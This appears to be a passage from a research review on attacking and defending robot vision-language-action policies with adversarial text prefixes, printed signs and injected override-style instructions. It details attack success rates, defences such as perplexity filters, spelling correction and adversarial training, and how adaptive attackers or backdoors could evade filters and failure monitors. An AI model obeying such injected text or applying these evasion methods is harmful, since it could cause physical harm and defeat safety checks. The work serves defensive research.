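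*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar division. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner checks the weather forecast and sends the action model instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the arm policy likewise receives a generated subtask as its language command.

Other layered systems keep the original text. The policy in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) receives both the user's instruction and the planner's version. *π0.7* (2026) describes a prompt that combines the task description with more detailed language, generated subgoal images and other information. Shi and colleagues also note that a system could pass simple, familiar commands directly to the arm policy.

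Some two-part models have no rewriting step that could discard stray text. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap, the upper part of Figure AI's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1 passes the lower part only an internal representation, not a sentence. GR00T N1 was among the most vulnerable models in the redirection experiments.

| System | What the arm policy receives | Does the user's text reach it? |
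|---|---|---|
| VIMA, OpenVLA | The user's command | Yes |
| Hi Robot | The planner's short command | Usually not, but simple commands may pass through |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | The planner's instruction | No |
| τ0-VLA | The generated subtask | No |
| *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models* | The user's instruction and the planner's version | Yes |
| π0.7 | The task description and further guidance | Yes |
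| Helix, GR00T N1 | An internal representation | Not as text, but its influence can pass through |

A newer approach removes the learned arm policy. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes systems in which a general-purpose model sends movement targets directly to the robot's controller. In an early evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed trained policies on many robot benchmarks without training for the specific tasks. In such systems, the user's text can reach the model that chooses the movements. But that model differs greatly from the imitation-trained policies in VIMA and LIBERO, so results for those policies are weak evidence of how it would respond to a prefix.

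### Can a prefix mislead the planner instead?

Rewriting protects the arm policy only if the planner handles the altered request correctly. The planner in Hi Robot receives the request again each time it writes a subtask. Suppose a prefix gave each subtask an independent 5% chance of being wrong. At one subtask per second, the chance of at least one wrong subtask in 30 seconds would be $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. The next subtask might correct the error, unless the arm had already dropped something fragile.

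*TRAP* tests how much control intermediate text or plans have over the arm by pairing the user's instruction for one task with a model's reasoning for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction, so an attacker would have to corrupt its reasoning. MolmoAct completed the task in the reasoning 12.94% of the time and the one in the instruction 16.26%, so altered user text might still affect its actions directly.

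Planners are also exposed to readable instructions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests these on teams of simulated household robots, sometimes by adding them to the task description. One kind imitates a system override, and another presents the attacker's goal as a notice about contaminated food. Such text works through its meaning, so a planner that understands language well may be more likely to act on it.

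### Misleading signs

An attacker can also reach a robot through its cameras. In experiments UC Santa Cruz publicised in January 2026 (*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*), printed signs changed the decisions of robot control systems. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The attacker must know the system's task and instructions and be able to query its vision-language model, but doesn't need the model's weights.

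In the search, a language model first suggests short phrases, tests them on several images and uses the results to suggest better ones. An optimiser then chooses a phrase and its colours together, looking for a sign that works across all the images. Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller open model. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, in percent. The first three rows use images that were not part of the search.

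| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car choosing an action on a road | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Small robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small robotic car, sign beside its path | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

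In the robotic-car test, another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop, but the signs carried instructions to proceed. In one case GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still followed the sign. The percentages are shares of photographs from the car's camera, not of completed drives.

Burbano and colleagues also simulated a drone landing from start to finish. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe. One fixed sign thus produced the outcome the attacker chose, but the test covered only one task with two possible landing sites, not many different commands.

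The photographs of the robotic car without a sign also lacked the object that held the sign, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of a new object. Other tests suggest that wording matters a lot. When the words were poorly chosen but the colours were optimised, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for only 6.3% of landing images and none of the police-car images.

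A sign optimised for one landing image at a time succeeded on 84.4% of those images but only 48.4% of new ones. A sign optimised for many images at once succeeded on 72.8% of those images and 71.4% of new ones. This strengthens the case for optimising prefixes across many commands.

People and vision-language models can both read a sign, and an attack using one works because the model treats the sign's meaning as relevant to the decision. A universal prefix, by contrast, is usually meaningless and enters as part of the command. Printing it on a sign wouldn't reproduce the attack, because a vision network would process the letters as an image and the tokeniser would never split them into the chosen tokens.

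Meaningless images succeeded much less often than readable signs in the landing task. Burbano and colleagues optimised a visual patch using the weights of another model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the signs were tested on other models.

### A weak threat today, but a useful test

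A meaningless prefix is a poor way to disrupt a robot today. The attacker needs access to the command and knowledge of the model, and the text would look suspicious to anyone who saw it. A readable sign doesn't require access to the command channel, and ordinary words are enough to disable some policies.

Developers testing their own robots face none of these obstacles, because they have the weights and can send any text to the policy. An optimised prefix can reveal weaknesses that random text misses, as it did on VIMA's Visual Manipulation task, where random prefixes were almost harmless.

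Such a test can prove that a policy is vulnerable but can't prove that it is safe. If $F(p_a)$ is the failure rate under a prefix $p_a$, and $\hat{p}_a$ is the prefix the search found, then

$$\max_{p_a} F(p_a) \ge F(\hat{p}_a)$$

A low failure rate may only mean that the search was weak. On the same VIMA task, plain GCG found prefixes that caused failure in 32.4% of episodes, while Zhao and colleagues reached 81.8% with a different loss.

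Developers should test both the arm policy by itself and the complete system. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that can work with any lower-level action model, while Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 accepts text instructions directly. The same action model could therefore take instructions from a planner in one product and directly from users in another. If a prefix disrupts the arm policy when it is tested by itself but not the complete system, the robot's safety depends on the planner, and a later update that lets simple commands bypass the planner could expose the weakness.

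Existing safety tests for planners address other risks. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a benchmark that checks whether a planner enforces safety rules, monitors its surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible, and asks people for clarification. A planner could do well on all four and still write the wrong subtask when a request begins with an optimised string.

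## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they work?

No one appears to have tested a defence against an optimised universal prefix on a robot policy. Zhao and colleagues tested none, but called for research on making these systems more robust. The closest experiment is in *STRONG-VLA*, by Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), who trained three VLAs on damaged commands. When random gibberish preceded the command, this training raised π0's success rate from 54.5% to 90.5%. Because the gibberish was random, a prefix optimised to cause harm could still be much more damaging.

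Researchers have built many defences against related attacks. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) includes some against backdoors and misleading printed text. Most of the tests it lists took place in simulation.

### Cleaning up the command

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning up a command before it reaches π0.5. They used LIBERO's Goal suite and their own attack, which makes small edits to the command to redirect the robot to a goal the attacker chose.

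| Cleaning step | Normal success retained | Attack success | Attack texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Unicode normalisation (standard forms for unusual characters) | 99.7% | 92.4% | 18.9% |
| Whitespace normalisation | 99.4% | 83.7% | 41.8% |
| Punctuation stripping | 98.6% | 58.3% | 73.6% |
| Spelling correction | 96.9% | 31.8% | 82.7% |
| Replacement with the nearest validated task | 94.2% | 7.4% | 100.0% |

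Each defence disabled only some of the attack texts it changed: about 29% for tidying whitespace, 53% for stripping punctuation, and 80% for correcting spelling. These figures assume that the texts each defence left unchanged still worked.

The last step compares the command with a fixed list of tasks and passes on the closest entry, so the policy never reads the attacker's text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues recommend this approach, but it prevents the robot from taking open-ended commands. A user who wants the bowl slightly to the left of the stove gets one of the standard tasks or nothing. This limitation is minor on a suite of ten tasks but serious for a household robot.

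Two figures for this step are puzzling. A normal command should match its own entry on the list, yet 5.8% of normal success was lost. The search accepted only texts whose closest match was the original command, so the remaining 7.4% of attacks should have failed too. Perhaps the defence measured closeness differently from the search, or its list used wording that π0.5 handled less well.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues appear to have tested each defence only on adversarial texts found without that defence in place. An attacker who knew about the spelling corrector could run every candidate through it during the search and keep only the edits that survive. For example, the attack's rules allow adding the word "carefully", which contains no misspelling to correct. The 31.8% figure therefore probably underestimates what a prepared attacker could achieve. Replacing the instruction with a task from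 a list is harder to get around, because an attacker can at most make the system pick the wrong task.

We can only infer how these steps would affect a meaningless 25-token prefix. The example that Zhao and colleagues published is mostly letters, with pieces of English, French and German words run together and very little punctuation. Unicode and whitespace normalisation would leave most of it intact, and stripping punctuation would remove only a few characters. Even a small change can make the tokeniser split nearby letters differently, but no one has measured how much of this a prefix can undergo and still work.

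An English spelling corrector would probably rewrite much of the adversarial prefix. The result would still be odd, but it would no longer be the string the search selected, so it might have little effect on VIMA, which mostly ignores random prefixes. The corrector might also leave a fragment unchanged if no dictionary word is close to it. Spelling correction would not help the SmolVLA models, which fail when someone adds two ordinary words.

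Replacing an instruction with the nearest task on a list works better or worse depending on how the system measures distance. Suppose it counts character edits, and an attacker puts a 150-character prefix before "put the bowl on the stove". Deleting the prefix recovers the command in 150 edits, but a longer command on the list can be closer. "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" has 43 characters, compared with 25 for the stove command. If those 43 characters occur in order in the attacker's text, deleting everything else takes only 150 + 25 − 43 = 132 edits, and the robot opens the drawer. An attacker could arrange this deliberately, and a long prefix might come close to it by chance.

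A distance limit would fix the problem. If the system refused any text more than a dozen edits from every listed task, it would reject the prefix and could ask the user to repeat the command. The arm would not move, but an untargeted ASR would still count the refusal as a successful attack because the task was not done.

### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

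$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If each of a command's 10 tokens has a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. Adding 25 tokens with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each raises it to about 7,200, so a filter with a limit of 100 would catch the prefix easily. It would probably miss a misspelling. A command with nine ordinary tokens and three fragments at 1 in 1,000 has a perplexity of only 32.

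Robot commands suit this kind of filter. *SABER* describes them as typically short, structured and easy to inspect, and *VLA Grounder* (2026) cites audits that found the instructions in robot training data to be highly repetitive. Developers could therefore set a strict limit, at the risk of rejecting unusually phrased commands.

No one appears to have published a test of a perplexity filter on a robot's commands, with or without an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could add the prefix's perplexity to the loss:

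$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \gamma \log \mathrm{PPL}(p_a \oplus p)$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up for more natural text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues note that attacks on other language models already use fluency constraints in their search. It is unknown whether a fluent prefix could harm VIMA as much as a meaningless one.

Some policies fail when given fluent text that nobody optimised as an attack. When Xie and colleagues put a description of the room before the command, π0's success rate fell from 89.8% to 2.3%. The description was ordinary English, so a perplexity filter would have let it through. A length limit would be a better safeguard in that case.

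### Voting over altered copies

Another defence relies on optimised strings failing when a few of their characters change. The system makes several copies of the command, changes some characters at random in each, runs the policy on every copy and takes the most common action bin. If the policy outputs continuous actions, the system could take the median instead.

Suppose a defence makes 11 altered copies of the prompt and takes the majority action. If each copy has an independent 70% chance of giving the right action, because the changes broke the prefix and spared the command, the majority is right 92% of the time. A chatbot might need only one such decision, but a robot makes one at every step. With fresh copies each time, the chance of 20 correct decisions in a row is about 20%. The arm can recover from some errors, so the real success rate could be higher.

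Voting also takes time. OpenVLA runs at about six steps per second, so processing 11 copies one after another would produce one action every 1.8 seconds. Processing them in parallel would help if the hardware allowed it.

The random changes can also cause failures themselves. VIMA tolerates damaged words well, but in Xie and colleagues' tests, replacing some letters with look-alikes cut OpenVLA's success rate from 70.3% to 44.3%. For a model that fragile, most of the votes could be wrong even without an attacker.

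This method also seems to have no published results on robot commands. An attacker who expected it could average the loss over many random changes during the search, which would favour prefixes that still work after such changes. Combining predictions without altering the text gives limited protection. VLA-0 does this, and the redirection attack still usually succeeded on it.

### Weakening the strongest attention

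Ben-Tov and colleagues found that strong jailbreak suffixes dominate a chat model's attention, and used this to build a defence that needs no retraining. It takes all the contributions that the user's text makes, through attention, to the template tokens just before the reply, and multiplies the 1% with the highest attention weights by 0.1. The defence can run on every request because it doesn't require identifying which part of the text is the attack.

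The defence was tested on 1,500 jailbreak prompts for each model, built from GCG suffixes. Any loss in normal performance was measured with AlpacaEval, which scores the quality of replies, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
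| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

These are large reductions for a loss of about two points or less. However, the suffixes came from searches against the undefended models, and an attacker could instead run GCG with the suppression switched on.

A robot policy has no chat template, so developers would have to choose other connections to weaken. In OpenVLA, the natural choice is the attention from action tokens to text. In VIMA, it is the controller's cross-attention to the command, but weakening that would not undo any changes the prefix had already made to the command's vectors in the encoder. In π0.5, the command reaches the actions mostly through the image tokens, so developers would have to weaken the connections between text and images.

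A defence that weakens the largest single attention contribution could also weaken the wrong token. If a key word scores 5 for relevance and each of 25 prefix tokens scores 4, the key word keeps about 10% of the attention, while each prefix token gets only 3.6%. The defence would therefore weaken the key word first. This may barely change a chat model's reply, but when a robot is choosing between a stove and a plate, that word can decide the whole task.

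*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes IGAR, a method that shifts a VLA's attention towards the instruction when the policy relies too heavily on the image. The model processes an adversarial prefix as part of the instruction, so IGAR could strengthen an attack as well as the command.

### Training on damaged commands

Adversarial training is a standard way to make a model resist altered inputs. During training, an inner search looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most harm, and the model then learns to give the right action anyway:

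$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(\pi_\theta;\, \delta(\text{input}),\, a^*\big)\Big]$$

Xie and colleagues skip the inner search and choose the damage at random. They train the model first on damaged commands and then on damaged images, increasing the severity within each part. Random gibberish grows from at most a quarter of the command's length to its full length. A final stage uses only clean data to restore normal performance. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, in percent, before and after this training.

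| Text added | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 → 69.3 | 96.5 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 92.5 |
| Random gibberish before the command | 54.0 → 70.8 | 95.5 → 97.0 | 54.5 → 90.5 |
| Random gibberish after it | 25.8 → 65.3 | 93.0 → 96.5 | 39.0 → 88.8 |
| Hand-written order to ignore the command, before it | 54.0 → 69.5 | 1.5 → 86.3 | 52.5 → 87.5 |
| Hand-written order to ignore the command, after it | 36.0 → 66.0 | 1.8 → 72.3 | 68.8 → 90.3 |
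| Description of the room, before it | 24.8 → 51.8 | 1.8 → 70.0 | 2.3 → 18.0 |
| Description of irrelevant objects, before it | 17.5 → 32.5 | 2.3 → 63.5 | 3.0 → 23.3 |

Training almost removed the effect of gibberish while reducing normal performance little or not at all. It helped much less with the two kinds of description, which were absent from the training data, and π0 still failed in at least three quarters of the episodes that used them. Protection against one kind of prefix evidently extends only partly to other kinds, and an optimised prefix might count as a new kind even though it looks like gibberish to a person.

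Testing with random text can be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT was almost immune to gibberish before any special training, yet a single readable sentence in front of the command cut its success rate to 1.5%. It is unclear whether the models had seen such sentences in training, because Xie and colleagues describe them in one place as held out for testing but group them with the damage used in training when reporting averages.

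The staged procedure contributes only part of the gain. On the kinds of damaged text that the paper counts as seen in training, simply mixing clean and damaged examples raised OpenVLA's average success from 47.1% to 65.6%, and the full method raised it to 68.1%.

Results on a physical arm were mixed. With a hand-written prefix, the trained OpenVLA-OFT put a carrot in a bowl in 10 of 10 trials, while the untrained version never succeeded. On a second task, putting a cube on a plate, training raised success under attack only from 1 trial in 10 to 2, and success without an attack fell from 8 to 6. Gibberish after the command made the untrained model fail in 19 of 20 trials on the arm, although it had little effect in simulation. A model that tolerates stray text in simulation may therefore lose that tolerance when developers adapt it to a real robot.

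Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, come closer to true adversarial training. They choose the most harmful type of disturbance as training proceeds, by picking the type $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_n(i) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N_n(i)}}$$

Here $r_n(i)$ is how much that type currently raises the training loss, and $N_n(i)$ is how often training has used it in $n$ steps. The second term makes rarely used types more likely to be chosen again. The table gives π0's success rates in percent.

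| Command | Original π0 | Randomly chosen disturbances | Guo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Different words, same meaning | 78.7 | 78.8 | 91.3 |
| Different sentence structure | 84.7 | 72.3 | 93.9 |
| Typing errors and distracting remarks | 79.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 |

The method helped a great deal with reworded commands but gained only one point on commands with errors and distractions, the kind most similar to a prefix. Exposure to randomly chosen disturbances made π0 much worse on these commands. Xie and colleagues report 88.3% on them for their method. However, the other π0 figures in their comparison are identical to those of Guo and colleagues and may have been taken from that earlier paper, so the two methods may not have been tested in the same way.

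Neither group trained against text that a search had optimised. Such training need not take a prohibitive amount of computation, because developers could reuse each universal prefix over many training steps. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, or 960,000 examples in all. A prefix search like the one on VIMA takes 19,200 evaluations, so a new search at every step would take 576 million. Reusing each prefix for 1,000 steps would reduce this to 30 searches and 576,000 evaluations, fewer than the number of training examples. Developers would then have to run new searches against the trained model, because it could resist the old prefixes and still be vulnerable to new ones.

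Defences against image attacks are more developed. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents an adversarial patch and a defence that retrains the policy's vision encoder on attacked images. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports that a weight change learned through this kind of training on some tasks can protect separately trained policies on other tasks. If this also worked for text attacks, a developer could train one defence and reuse it for many robots.

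Researchers studying image attacks have also tested a defence against an attacker who adapts to it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) presents a detector that checks whether the model's view of the robot matches the robot's own position readings. The researchers then optimised new patches against OpenVLA that had to leave the robot's visual features undisturbed. As they tightened this constraint, the patches did less harm, until they were about as weak as a patch of random noise. An equivalent test for text would run the prefix search with the spelling corrector, filter or attention suppression in place.

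### Limits on movement

Protection can also come after the policy, when it has chosen an action but the arm has not yet moved. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes filters that replace an unsafe action $u$ with the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \in \Omega_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a - u \rVert^2$$

The set $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ contains the actions that respect limits such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from obstacles. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.6 metres per second and the limit is 0.25, the filter reduces the arm's speed to 0.25. The filter does not use the text, so a prefix cannot directly influence it.

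Limits on force work through the motor controller. A compliant controller behaves like a spring with damping, and pushes with a force

$$F = K(x_{\text{goal}} - x) - Bv$$

where $x$ is the arm's position, $v$ its velocity, $K$ the stiffness and $B$ the damping. If a wrong action sets the goal 5 centimetres below a table top, an arm at rest on the surface with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre presses down with 100 newtons. At a stiffness of 200, it presses with 10.

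These limits can prevent dangerous movements but not mistaken ones. In VIMA's yellow-square case, the arm picked up a red object instead, and it could have done so slowly, gently and inside its workspace. Strict limits also block some useful actions. According to the survey, repeated corrections can push the robot into situations unlike its training data, where it is more likely to fail.

Failure detectors look for signs that an episode is going wrong. SAFE, one of the detectors in the survey, monitors the policy's internal features for unusual patterns. It might detect a universal prefix quickly, because the search by Zhao and colleagues rewards unusual features in the self-attention layers. An attacker could drop that term from the loss function with little effect on the attack's success at 25 tokens. The prefix would still have to change the controller's final output, so SAFE might still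 detect it.

Detection speed also matters. Monitors that use a large vision-language model to judge the robot's behaviour run about once per second, and an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 25 centimetres between checks. A faster detector called RC-NF responds in under 100 milliseconds, in which the same arm travels less than 2.5 centimetres. It learns how the robot and the relevant objects normally move in each task, and can have the robot return to an earlier state or replan.

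Attackers can also design attacks to evade such detectors. SilentDrift, a backdoor described in the same survey, bends the arm's path so smoothly that detectors that check for physically abnormal motion miss it.

A monitor that checks the robot's movements against the user's command could in principle catch a safe movement towards the wrong object, which a speed or force limit cannot. If the monitor reads the same altered text as the policy, the prefix may mislead both, so it should receive a copy of the command taken before the point where an attacker could add anything.
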